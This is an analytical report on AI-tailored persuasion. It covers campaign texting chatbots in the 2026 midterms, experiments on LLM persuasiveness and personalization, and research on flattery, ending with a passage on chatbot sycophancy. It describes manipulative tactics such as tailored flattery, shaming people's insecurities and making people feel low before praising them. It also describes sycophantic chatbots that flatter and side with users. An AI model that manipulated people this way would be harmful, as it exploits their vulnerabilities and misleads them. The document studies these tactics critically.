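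In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used chatbots that could hold a separate text conversation with each voter. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases and the AI takes over when someone replies. One vendor, Convos, tells campaigns to limit that first text to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Deseret News (2026) reported that Convos's models draw entirely on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. A rival product, described by Mitchell (2026) in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, builds a persona from the candidate's platform, voting record and approved messaging, and answers in the candidate's voice.

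The number of campaigns that used such tools is hard to establish. Convos told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and by July it was about halfway to that goal. Experts NPR interviewed said Republicans have taken up AI faster, but some Democrats use it too. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI" but still had chatbots text voters. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, he explained that the campaign wanted people to "feel seen and listened to".

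Tom Carroll of Convos calls the product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and says it replies within 30 seconds in any language. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says some people talk to its bot for hours, though by his own figures only about 5–10% of people reply, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million messages by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. These figures don't measure whether anyone changed their vote.

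NPR reports that the bots also record what each voter wants from a representative, and that campaigns use this to shape later messages. If a voter mentions a sick parent while asking about hospital funding, that detail goes into the voter's profile, and the campaign can use it without going through a platform's ad auction. This arrangement best suits tailored flattery or shame, because the sender has both the profile and the system that writes the messages, and can send them straight to someone's phone.

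Whether voters are told that they are texting with an AI depends on where they live and who is texting. According to NPR, North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reported that Convos encourages its clients to mention the AI in the opening text. Josh Justice, who runs the conventional texting platform Peerly, doubts that this is enough. Justice thinks a disclaimer makes AI texting a lot better but defeats the original purpose, which was contact between people. Peerly competes with the AI vendors, so Justice has a commercial reason to object, but the point is fair. A campaign that wants voters to feel listened to is relying on a misunderstanding if no person reads their replies.

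### What the $137 million bought

The best-known figure about AI in the midterms measures spending on AI-made political advertisements, not the tailoring of messages. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reported $137 million of this spending, up from less than $50,000 that the group had found in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the money went on 220 campaign videos through 11 October, and that Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88% of it.

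Spending on AI-generated political ads rose quickly over the year. In May, the group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* counted 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads and just under $80 million. A week after the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a newer total of $187 million. That is less than 2% of all campaign ad spending, which Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, put at more than $10 billion in late October.

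Almost none of this can have been tailored in the sense used here. The $137 million spent on 220 videos averages about $620,000 per video, which makes sense only if a great many people see the same one. The group looked at broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital advertising. Campaigns can aim the last two at chosen households, so some of the money may have paid for microtargeting, but the group's published figures don't separate it out. Even a microtargeted video would have been the same for everyone who received it.

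The count would also miss tailored messages that contain only text, such as an AI-written fundraising email. Researchers found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, and they call their total an undercount. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that only 27% of the 220 advertisements carried a disclaimer, which 30 states require.

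Such emails are probably common. Greenwood reports that political professionals now use AI to draft them, among other tasks, and cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83% of respondents used AI tools at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Campaign fundraisers praised and scolded supporters long before LLMs, so some of the AI-drafted emails presumably do the same.

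Documented examples of flattery or shame are much harder to find. The most prominent AI advertisement of the campaign, from the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton, showed a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis and drawing in a Bible with crayons. The ad ridiculed Talarico but did not flatter or shame viewers. Parsi's hope that voters would feel "seen" is closer to flattery, but it refers to attention rather than praise.

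Experiments show that models can affirm people when asked to persuade them politically. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) rated the persuasion techniques used by models from four developers. With a plain prompt, all four scored higher for tailoring their messages than for building rapport and affirming the other person. On rapport and affirmation, Grok scored highest (3.53) and Gemini lowest (2.57). GPT scored 3.25 with the plain prompt and 2.69 with one labelled "info". The amount of affirmation therefore depends partly on the model a campaign uses and the instructions it writes.

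Most of the instructions that campaigns have given their bots are not public. Santalucia told NPR that clients are reluctant to go public, partly to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because they don't know how voters would react. Outsiders can see a text conversation only if the campaign, the vendor or the voter shares it, whereas they can record a television advertisement themselves. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore weak evidence that AI-written flattery and shame are rare.

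## How persuasive AI-written messages are, and what tailoring adds

A campaign that has a chatbot write to each voter separately assumes that AI-written text can change people's minds, and that it does so better when tailored to the individual. Researchers have strong evidence that AI-written text persuades, but most attempts to measure what tailoring adds have found a small gain or none.

### Persuasion without a profile

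Bai and colleagues (2025) tested LLM-written arguments about policies such as gun bans and carbon taxes. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that these messages shifted attitudes about as much as human-written ones did. The two seem to have worked differently, since persuasion was associated with readers finding the AI messages factual and logical but the human-written ones original.

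Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the AI much stronger opponents. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

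| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on the agreement scale. Of those who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

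The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached to compete against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, since participants mostly couldn't tell which were accurate.

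This has little to do with the recipient's self-image. The researchers told the AI to argue with information, so the experiments don't show how well it would have done with praise or shame. The human conversations offer a hint. In most of them, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

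In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of the change in attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This may not matter to a campaign that texts voters the week before an election, but it matters to a brand that wants to change how people see it.

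The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most advertisers get, and the participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model with no chance to reply. The written message therefore had an effect of about seven points, and most advertisements are far shorter than 200 words.

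The chatbots in the 2026 experiments had no profile of the person they were talking to, but they could respond to what that person said. Someone who worried about the cost of a policy could get an answer about cost. A conversation is therefore partly tailored even when the sender knows nothing about the person in advance, which leaves less for a profile to add.

### How to measure the gain from tailoring

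To measure the gain from tailoring, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a good generic one. Many instead write one message for extraverts and another for introverts, show both to everyone, and check whether people respond better to the one that matches their personality. This design tests whether matching matters, but it overstates what a sender would gain, because a sender who didn't tailor would rarely use a message written for the opposite personality.

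In the earlier gym example, 5% of the mailing list joined after a good generic message and 6% after a tailored one. Suppose that only 3% join after a mismatched message, such as one that praises the discipline of someone who has hardly trained all year. The tailored message beats the mismatched one by three percentage points, but the gain from tailoring is still only one point, because the generic message already persuades 5%. If a better generic message persuaded 6.5% to join, the tailored message would still beat the mismatched one by three points, but it would do half a point worse than the generic one.

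Measuring what tailoring adds requires a good generic message for comparison. A researcher who puts much more work into the tailored prompt than the generic one will find a gain that a competent copywriter could have eliminated by improving the generic message.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested generic, tailored and mismatched messages in the same experiments. Each American participant saw six short posts from cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Tailored posts suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, while mismatched posts suited someone with roughly the opposite profile, so a young left-wing atheist might see an appeal meant for an older religious conservative.

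In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly personalized posts received a larger share of the donated money than falsely personalized ones, by 3.8 percentage points, but did not do significantly better than generic posts. The experiment mainly found that false personalization made posts less effective. If Caffier and colleagues had left out the generic posts, the results would have looked like evidence that personalization works.

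That penalty matters more outside the laboratory. In most of these experiments, participants fill in a questionnaire and the model gets their real answers, whereas advertisers often have to guess. In the gym example, 6% of readers join after a correct guess, 3% after a wrong one and 5% after the generic message, so tailoring wins more members only if the gym guesses correctly for more than two thirds of its readers. The invented classifier for body shame in the earlier example was right about only 28% of the people it flagged. At that rate, 3.8% of them would join, compared with 5% if the gym sent them all the generic message.

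Researchers also need very large samples to detect a small gain. A common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The 16 comes from the usual requirements that an experiment have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Meeting both requires a true difference about 2.8 times its standard error. With *n* people in each of two groups, the squared standard error is twice the variance divided by *n*. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16, times the variance over the squared difference.

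Attitudes measured on a scale from 0 to 100 often have a standard deviation of about 25. With that much variation, detecting a one-point gain from tailoring takes about 10,000 people who read the tailored message and another 10,000 who read the generic one. Detecting a half-point gain takes about 40,000 in each group. Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring people's attitudes beforehand and adjusting for them. If the answers before and after correlate at 0.8, detecting a one-point gain takes about 3,600 people in each group, which is still more than most studies have. When a study of a few hundred people finds no significant gain, it has usually ruled out a large gain, but a small one is still possible.

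### Ratings and stated preferences

The evidence for tailoring that seems strongest comes mostly from studies that ask people what they think of a message. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments in which GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political or health messages to suit people's personality, politics or values. People often preferred the messages that matched them, particularly on extraversion and openness. Later papers, such as the one by Meguellati and colleagues, tend to cite this work as showing that personalized messages beat generic ones. But most of the experiments compared messages written for different kinds of people, and only the last one included a generic message.

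In that experiment, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for each of 297 people, based on the personality trait that most set that person apart from the average. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the tailored version first said they would pay $117 more than those who saw a generic version first. For a pair of Nike sneakers, neither the ratings nor the stated prices differed significantly. The experiment is evidence that tailoring helps, but the purchases were hypothetical and the generic advertisements were a weak comparison, written from a one-sentence prompt with no attempt to find a good one.

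Political advertisements gave a similar result. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported four studies on openness to experience. According to Tech Policy Press' *Study suggests we should worry about political microtargeting powered by generative AI*, they had a language model rate real Facebook political advertisements for their appeal to open people, then asked participants how persuasive the advertisements were. They also had ChatGPT write versions for people high or low in openness, and participants found the version that matched their personality more persuasive. This again compares matched messages with mismatched ones, so even if the result is correct, a tailored advertisement may be no more persuasive than a good generic one.

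Such results may be inconsistent because models can change a message's content as well as its style when they tailor it. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write pairs of messages for Chinese participants, one for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it. In their first study, matching worked only for flu vaccine messages aimed at conscientious people. The researchers noticed that the model had changed what it said about the product as well as how it said it. The smartwatch message for unadventurous people covered health monitoring and mobile payment, while the one for open-minded people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it did.

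So in the next two studies Xu and colleagues told the model which features to mention and let it vary only the style. Matching then worked much more reliably. In the last study, which covered products and causes from bottled water to disaster relief, the effect of matching was significant in 16 of 18 tests. Each pair of messages contributed three tests on closely related questions about the same text, so the count is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, it is plausible that a message that flatters the reader's taste also has to tell them what the product does.

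Participants also preferred an extraverted style for a music festival and a warm, caring one for disaster relief, whatever their own personality. The preference for the extraverted festival message was at least as strong as any of the matching effects in the same study. A quiet festival advertisement tailored to introverts gives up that broad appeal for a closer fit, so it might well do worse, even among introverts, than a generic one that is loud and sociable. Xu and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't include a generic message.

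Meguellati and colleagues tested whether a model could tailor advertisements to openness and neuroticism as well as a human expert. In a study of 400 people, the model did as well, with 51.1% of choices going to the AI-written advertisement and 48.9% to the human-written one. Both were tailored, so the study didn't measure what tailoring added. In a second study, of 800 people, the advertisements used appeals meant to work on anyone, such as citing an authority or pointing out that other people approve, and people chose the AI's advertisement 59.1% of the time. This shows that an untailored AI advertisement can be strong, but the larger lead doesn't prove that generic appeals suit AI better, because the two studies used different materials, including images in the second.

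### Political attitudes

Studies that measure attitude change have mostly found that tailoring adds very little. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran the first large test, with 8,587 participants. They fed participants' demographic and political details into GPT-4 in real time to write messages tailored to them on one of four political issues. The tailored messages shifted attitudes by 4.83 points and the untailored ones by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that tailoring helped or backfired.

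Margetts said that the leaders of big technology firms had made "grand claims" about microtargeting with such models, and that the study went some way towards challenging them. In the same announcement, University of Oxford (2024) suggested that the result may have arisen because even the best models of the time could not always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups. If a model can't predict what retired Catholic nurses think about immigration, telling it that a reader is one won't help it much in tailoring a message.

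Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024 with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about what teachers may bring into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways: a single generic message, a message tailored to the person's demographics and politics, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. Most versions shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, and the interview was often the weakest of the four.

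Argyle and colleagues say their samples let them detect a difference of two points between versions, and probably 1.5, but not reliably a smaller one. They also suggest that some background information that is hard to obtain might work better than the demographics they used.

A much larger study, by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, did find a gain from personalization, but a very small one. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers personalized the conversations by giving the model the person's initial opinion and written explanation of it, by training models on conversations labelled with personal data, and by training a second model to pick the reply it predicted would work best on that person. Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method in any of the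 studies added more than one point.

For comparison, the average conversation shifted attitudes by 9.4 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, added 2.29 points, about five times as much as personalization. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen and share experiences as some canvassers do, made it less persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive.

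This result is compatible with those of the smaller studies, which would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points even if it existed. By the rule of thumb above, detecting it would take about 54,000 people in each group, or about 19,000 with a good measure of attitudes beforehand. The models in the 2025 study held conversations, so they could respond to people's objections with or without a profile. The gain might be larger for a single message that people can't reply to, although neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues found one.

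A campaign might still want the 0.43-point gain, because personalizing a message with an LLM costs almost nothing and small differences decide close elections. But participants in this study told the researchers their opinions. If a campaign guessed them from a voter file instead, wrong guesses would erase some or all of the gain.

### Clicks and money

Advertisers care more about what people do than about their attitudes, and the results on behavior are mixed. The clearest gain comes from a field test by Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor with more than 21,000 customers of an Indian online retailer. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes the test. Customers received marketing messages on WhatsApp with either a video of an AI-generated spokesperson delivering a script based on their past purchases, a video that was the same for everyone, or a personalized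 picture with text, which is the usual format. The click-through rate for the personalized video was 9.4% higher than for the personalized picture and 6.5% higher than for the generic video.

Only the 6.5% measures a gain from tailoring, because the comparison with the picture also involves switching to video. Zaino doesn't give the underlying rates, so the increase could be relative or in percentage points. A relative increase would raise a click-through rate of 10% to 10.65%, while an increase in percentage points would raise it to 16.5%, which would be remarkable. A relative increase of 6.5% would be about what Meta achieved by training its AdLlama model on everyone's clicks, without any tailoring.

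Kumar and Kapoor wonder how much of the effect was novelty. Each customer saw one message, and a talking video that refers to a recent order may attract a click just because it is strange. The retailer's marketing team controlled the wording and used AI only to produce the videos. The test is therefore good evidence that personalized video can attract clicks, but it provides little evidence about whether an LLM can find the right words for a particular person.

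El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested wording directly in live campaigns on Meta's platforms in the UK. They had three models write advertisements for a travel article from *The Guardian* and chose the best ones. Some were tailored to women, men, 18-to-24-year-olds or people over 55 by changing the tone, adding a theme or stressing different parts of the article. Each group saw tailored advertisements, a generic one and a picture with no text. The researchers counted likes, comments and other reactions, and found no consistent gain from any kind of tailoring.

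Among women, 27% of those who saw the advertisement with text in a tailored tone reacted to it, compared with 21% for the generic text and 26% for the picture with no text. The gap between the tailored and generic versions may therefore reflect bad generic text rather than a benefit from tailoring. Among people over 55, the tailored tone got 14% and the generic text 19%, the only effect that clearly went against tailoring. This was probably because the tailored text relied on an advertiser's unconvincing idea of how older people talk.

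The test was too small to reliably detect modest gains. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, and with reactions at around 22%, the rule of thumb implies that the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. Meta's testing tool also isn't a proper randomized experiment. It gives each version a separate audience, but Meta's software still selects who in that audience sees the advertisement, so any difference in reactions reflects that selection as well as the text.

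El Fraihi and colleagues then ran advertisements with no restrictions on who could see them and recorded whom Meta's delivery system showed them to. Without any text, 62.7% of the people who saw the advertisement were men. With text in a tone meant for women, the share fell to 54.4%. Stressing the parts of the article that would interest young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. Text aimed at people over 55 had the opposite of its intended effect, cutting their share from 14% to about 8% in two of its three versions.

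Tailored wording can change who sees a message even when it doesn't make those people respond more. The wording of a shaming message might also steer it towards insecure people, but the experiment covered only age and gender. Its results for older people show that such steering can fail badly.

Meta's system also made most of the tailored advertisements cheaper. For young adults, each reaction cost €0.10 for the advertisement in a tailored tone and €0.13 for the generic one. An advertiser who looks only at costs will conclude that tailoring works and keep doing it, and may be right as far as their budget is concerned.

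Personalized appeals clearly beat generic ones in only the second of Caffier and colleagues' two experiments, which had 642 participants. Correctly personalized appeals received an average of 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. The gain over generic appeals was about a quarter of a cent per appeal. Six appeals were competing for the same ten cents, so one charity's gain could come at another's expense. Personalization could therefore help a charity win a larger share of what people already give, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes people more generous.

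### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are side by side.

| Study | Profile used | Tailored message compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | One personality trait | Generic | Ratings and stated price | Gain for a trip, none clear for shoes |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Mismatched | Ratings | Matched did better |
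| Xu and colleagues | Personality | Mismatched | Preferences | Matched usually did better once the content was fixed |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Generic | Attitudes | No significant difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Generic | Attitudes | No significant difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions, own explanations, demographics | Conversation without a profile | Attitudes | Gain of 0.43 points |
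| Kumar and Kapoor | Past purchases | Generic video | Clicks | 6.5% higher |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | Age or gender | Generic | Likes and other reactions | No consistent gain |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic and mismatched | Donations | No clear gain over generic, then a small one |

Simchon and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, who report two of the most encouraging results for tailoring, compared tailored messages with mismatched ones. Studies that used a generic message for comparison found smaller and less consistent gains. This difference in design probably explains more of the disagreement between studies than anything else.

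Survey ratings are a poor guide to behaviour, and can either overstate or understate the effect of tailoring. When El Fraihi and colleagues showed their advertisements to 800 people in a survey, men, women and young adults all preferred the generic version, which had no advantage in the live campaign. People over 55 guessed that others their age would like the tailored tone best, but the tailored version had put that age group off. In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, participants rated the AI's personalized and generic posts as equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, even though personalized posts as a whole brought in more money.

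The profiles also differ in how much they reveal. A model told only that someone is a 60-year-old woman can do little more than guess, often from stereotypes. A record of what she bought last month is much more specific, which may be why the field test with purchase histories found a gain. But detail doesn't guarantee a gain. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models had people's own explanations of their opinions, which is about as specific as political information gets, and tailoring still added less than a point.

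The model's capability may affect the gain from tailoring less than one would expect. Matz and colleagues found gains with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, while Hackenburg and Margetts found none with the more capable GPT-4. A better model should make better use of a profile, but it also writes a better generic message, and the gain depends on how much more persuasive the tailored message is. None of these comparisons used a model as capable as those available in late 2026, so the gain could be larger or smaller now. The 2026 experiments against expert humans used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but didn't test what a profile would add.

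However, in a well-known study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people online, and El Fraihi and colleagues report that personalization significantly increased its persuasive impact. That result is compatible with a small average gain across many settings, and the 2025 study is the better guide to the average because its sample is far larger.

### Profiles without insecurities

Nearly all of these studies tailored messages to people's demographics, personality or politics. None of them identified what a person was ashamed of, wrote a message about it, and compared that message with a good generic one. They also didn't isolate the effect of praising people for the way they like to see themselves.

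The closest candidate is neuroticism, but researchers have mostly not tested messages tailored to it. Matz and colleagues decided not to write advertisements for neurotic people because they expected messages for emotionally stable people to appeal to them too. Meguellati and colleagues did include advertisements for neurotic people, but only to compare a model's work with a human expert's. An advertisement can also suit anxious readers without exploiting their anxiety, for example by offering a money-back guarantee.

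We therefore can't tell from the small average gains how well flattery or shame works when it fits the person. An insecurity may be the kind of hard-to-obtain information that Argyle and colleagues thought could make a difference. It is more personal than an age bracket, and it may bear more directly on a purchase than party preference does on an opinion about immigration. It is also harder to infer, and a wrong guess is more offensive, so the penalty that Caffier and colleagues found for false personalization could be much worse.

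A direct test would be easy to design. A gym could send its photo message to people who had said they disliked photos of themselves and to people who had not, then compare the results in each group with those of the best generic message it could find. An ethics board would have good reason to reject this test, which is partly why academic researchers have used travel articles and smartwatches instead. Platforms and large advertisers could run the test on their own customers without asking an ethics board, and they have no duty to publish the results.

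## Evidence on flattery

Psychologists have studied flattery since at least the 1960s, mostly by having someone compliment a customer, a student or an audience and then asking people what they thought of the flatterer. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments with chatbots that take their users' side. None of the experiments described here tested an advertisement or political message with AI-written praise tailored to the recipient's self-image. Across these experiments, the most consistent effect of praise is on people's opinion of whoever is praising them.

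### From praise to agreement

Flattery may work because people like those who praise them, and more readily trust and buy from people they like. *Captatio Benevolentiae* (Cavazza and Guidetti, 2018) reviews the research on this. A 1996 meta-analysis found that praise improved people's liking for the flatterer much more than their view of the flatterer's competence. Other studies found that customers were more likely to trust and comply with salespeople who complimented them. If flattery works through liking, it should matter little what the sender praises, and the goodwill should carry over to whatever the sender asks for next. The goodwill should also disappear if the reader decides the praise is insincere.

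A compliment might also work like a small gift, by making people feel obliged to give something back. If so, it should work best immediately, and only for the person who gave it. The evidence for this is thin. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Need help?* describes an experiment in which a researcher complimented some people who had just finished a sudoku, then pretended to drop some pens by accident. People complimented on their performance liked the researcher more than those who got no compliment, but picked up fewer pens. These preliminary findings are the opposite of what a feeling of obligation would produce.

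People return favours to computers that have done something useful for them. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. But a compliment from an AI system takes no effort to produce, and most readers know this, so they have little reason to feel they owe anything in return.

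The third explanation is that people try to live up to a flattering label. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* describes a classic study in which donors were more likely to give again if someone had called them "charitable". An advertisement can apply such a label implicitly. In one experiment reported in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, people felt more environmentally conscious after they received an advertisement for a "green" product. They had to know that it was targeted using their browsing history, because an untargeted advertisement implies nothing about the person seeing it.

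Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, found this pattern across four studies. The change in self-image also affected people's intention to buy the product and other behaviour that fitted the label. But self-image changed only when the label plausibly matched people's past behaviour, so the targeting had to be at least moderately accurate.

A label should therefore help only with requests that match it. A gym member who is told she is disciplined has a reason to take the 6 a.m. slot, but not to give Odell $15. The label might also lead her to exercise at a cheaper gym instead. This is the only one of the three explanations that gives the sender a strong reason to fit the praise to the person, and the only one under which a wrong profile ruins the effect.

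### Praise that people know is empty

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer. Some received praise presented as sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received generic feedback. Compared with the generic feedback group, people who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded similarly to people whose praise was presented as sincere.

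The similar results for sincere and empty praise are only weak evidence that sincerity makes no difference, because each group had only about 14 people. The difference between empty praise and no praise is more informative, since an effect has to be large to show up in such a small experiment. But the computer wasn't selling anything, so users had no sales motive to suspect.

An advertiser's motive for flattering people is obvious. The best-known experiments on flattery in advertising are by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, whose university in Hong Kong published a summary (HKUST, 2010). Participants read a department store's leaflet that praised their fashion sense, then rated the leaflet and the store. Those given five seconds to answer each question rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than those who could take as long as they liked.

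Chan and Sengupta propose that the leaflet produced two attitudes at once. The implicit attitude was a quick, automatic pleasant feeling about the store. The explicit attitude was the opinion readers formed after considering why a store would praise the taste of someone it had never met. Thinking about the motive changed what readers said about the store but didn't remove the pleasant feeling.

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, close to an even split. Of those who came back to choose three days later, 80% took it. Apparently, people's objection to the flattery faded sooner than the good feeling it gave them. Bad news about the store, such as high prices or a narrow range of clothes, also lowered explicit attitudes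 but not implicit ones.

Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that implicit attitudes better predicted whether people said they would shop at the store or join its club. These are stated intentions about an invented shop, and one of the studies had 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*. A coupon is also a much smaller commitment than a gym contract, which most people would consider for more than five seconds.

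Chan and Sengupta's result about self-esteem may matter most for personalized messages. Before showing people the leaflet, they asked some to write about a trait they valued in themselves and others about one they would like to change. The flattery had little or no effect on implicit attitudes in the first group, and a larger effect than usual in the second. People seem to get more out of praise when they feel bad about themselves.

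If that holds outside the laboratory, a profile could make flattery more effective even if the sender uses the same compliment for everyone. The sender would only need to know who felt low and when, which Facebook could detect in teenagers, according to the leaked document. A sender could also make people feel low first. For example, a gym could send its message about last year's photos on Monday and its praise for discipline on Tuesday. This would roughly follow Chan and Sengupta's procedure, though the first step would be crueller than theirs.

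### When suspicion cancels the effect

Other research on salespeople seems to contradict the leaflet experiments. Cavazza and Guidetti cite several studies in which flattery worked less well, or backfired, when customers suspected an ulterior motive. In one of them, published in 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani examined how easily a motive comes to mind and how much attention people have to spare to consider it. Both factors help to explain the difference, since suspicion takes effort and Chan and Sengupta's hurried participants had no time for it.

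A buyer who is comparing two cars will probably discount a compliment, while someone glancing at a text message in a supermarket queue may not. A delay between the praise and the decision should also make flattery more effective, so a test that only counts clicks within an hour would miss an effect that takes three days to appear.

Onlookers are harder to win over than the person being praised, who has a reason to believe the compliment. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that people who watch someone else receive a seemingly sincere compliment may think well of the flatterer on reflection, but may also spontaneously compare themselves with the person praised, which can make them resent the flatterer. A personalized message avoids this problem because nobody else sees it.

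### Praising an audience

Cavazza and Guidetti tested flattery in political speeches, where people other than those being praised also hear the praise. In their first experiment, 63 Italian students read part of a speech by an invented candidate for a university board. In one version, the candidate told students of the reader's own department that he had "always valued" them. These readers rated him 5.31 out of 7 on a scale that combined their view of his qualities with their intention to vote for him. Readers of a version without the compliment rated him 4.61. When he said the same thing to philosophy students, readers from other departments rated him 4.98, which did not differ significantly from either other rating.

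The second experiment had a politician speak to either students or farmers, with or without a few lines calling the audience creative, intelligent and a resource for the country. All 134 readers included in the analysis were students. They rated the politician as follows:

| Audience of the speech | Without praise | With praise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students | 4.27 | 4.52 | 0.25 |
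| Farmers | 4.02 | 4.34 | 0.32 |

Praise helped the politician slightly, and about as much when he praised farmers as when he praised the students. The benefit from praising farmers can't have come from the students enjoying a compliment to themselves or trying to live up to it. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that observers judge speakers by the attitudes they express, so someone who says nice things about others seems nice. In earlier experiments, Cavazza found that even complimenting a rival made a candidate seem more trustworthy, though no more competent.

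These results give a campaign little reason to tailor its compliments. If students warm to a candidate who praises farmers, he can give everyone the same speech. But the evidence is weak. Each cell of the table represents only about 33 people, both experiments barely reached statistical significance, and readers knew nothing else about the candidate, not even his party. Readers were no more suspicious when he flattered his audience, but they might be if they learned that he had told the farmers and the students the same thing.

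Cavazza and Guidetti also cite a 2006 finding that praising people as members of a group produces feelings at least as strong as praising them individually does, unless the compliment matches a stereotype of the group. Nurses, for example, might be tired of hearing that they are caring. A model given only someone's job or age is likely to produce that sort of compliment.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

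Most of the AI evidence concerns sycophancy, which combines praise with agreement and a one-sided choice of arguments. Du and colleagues point out that skilled human flatterers create openings for praise, while chatbots mostly wait until the user has expressed an opinion or a feeling. Unlike these chatbots, an advertiser has to start the conversation, and so has to guess what the reader wants to hear.

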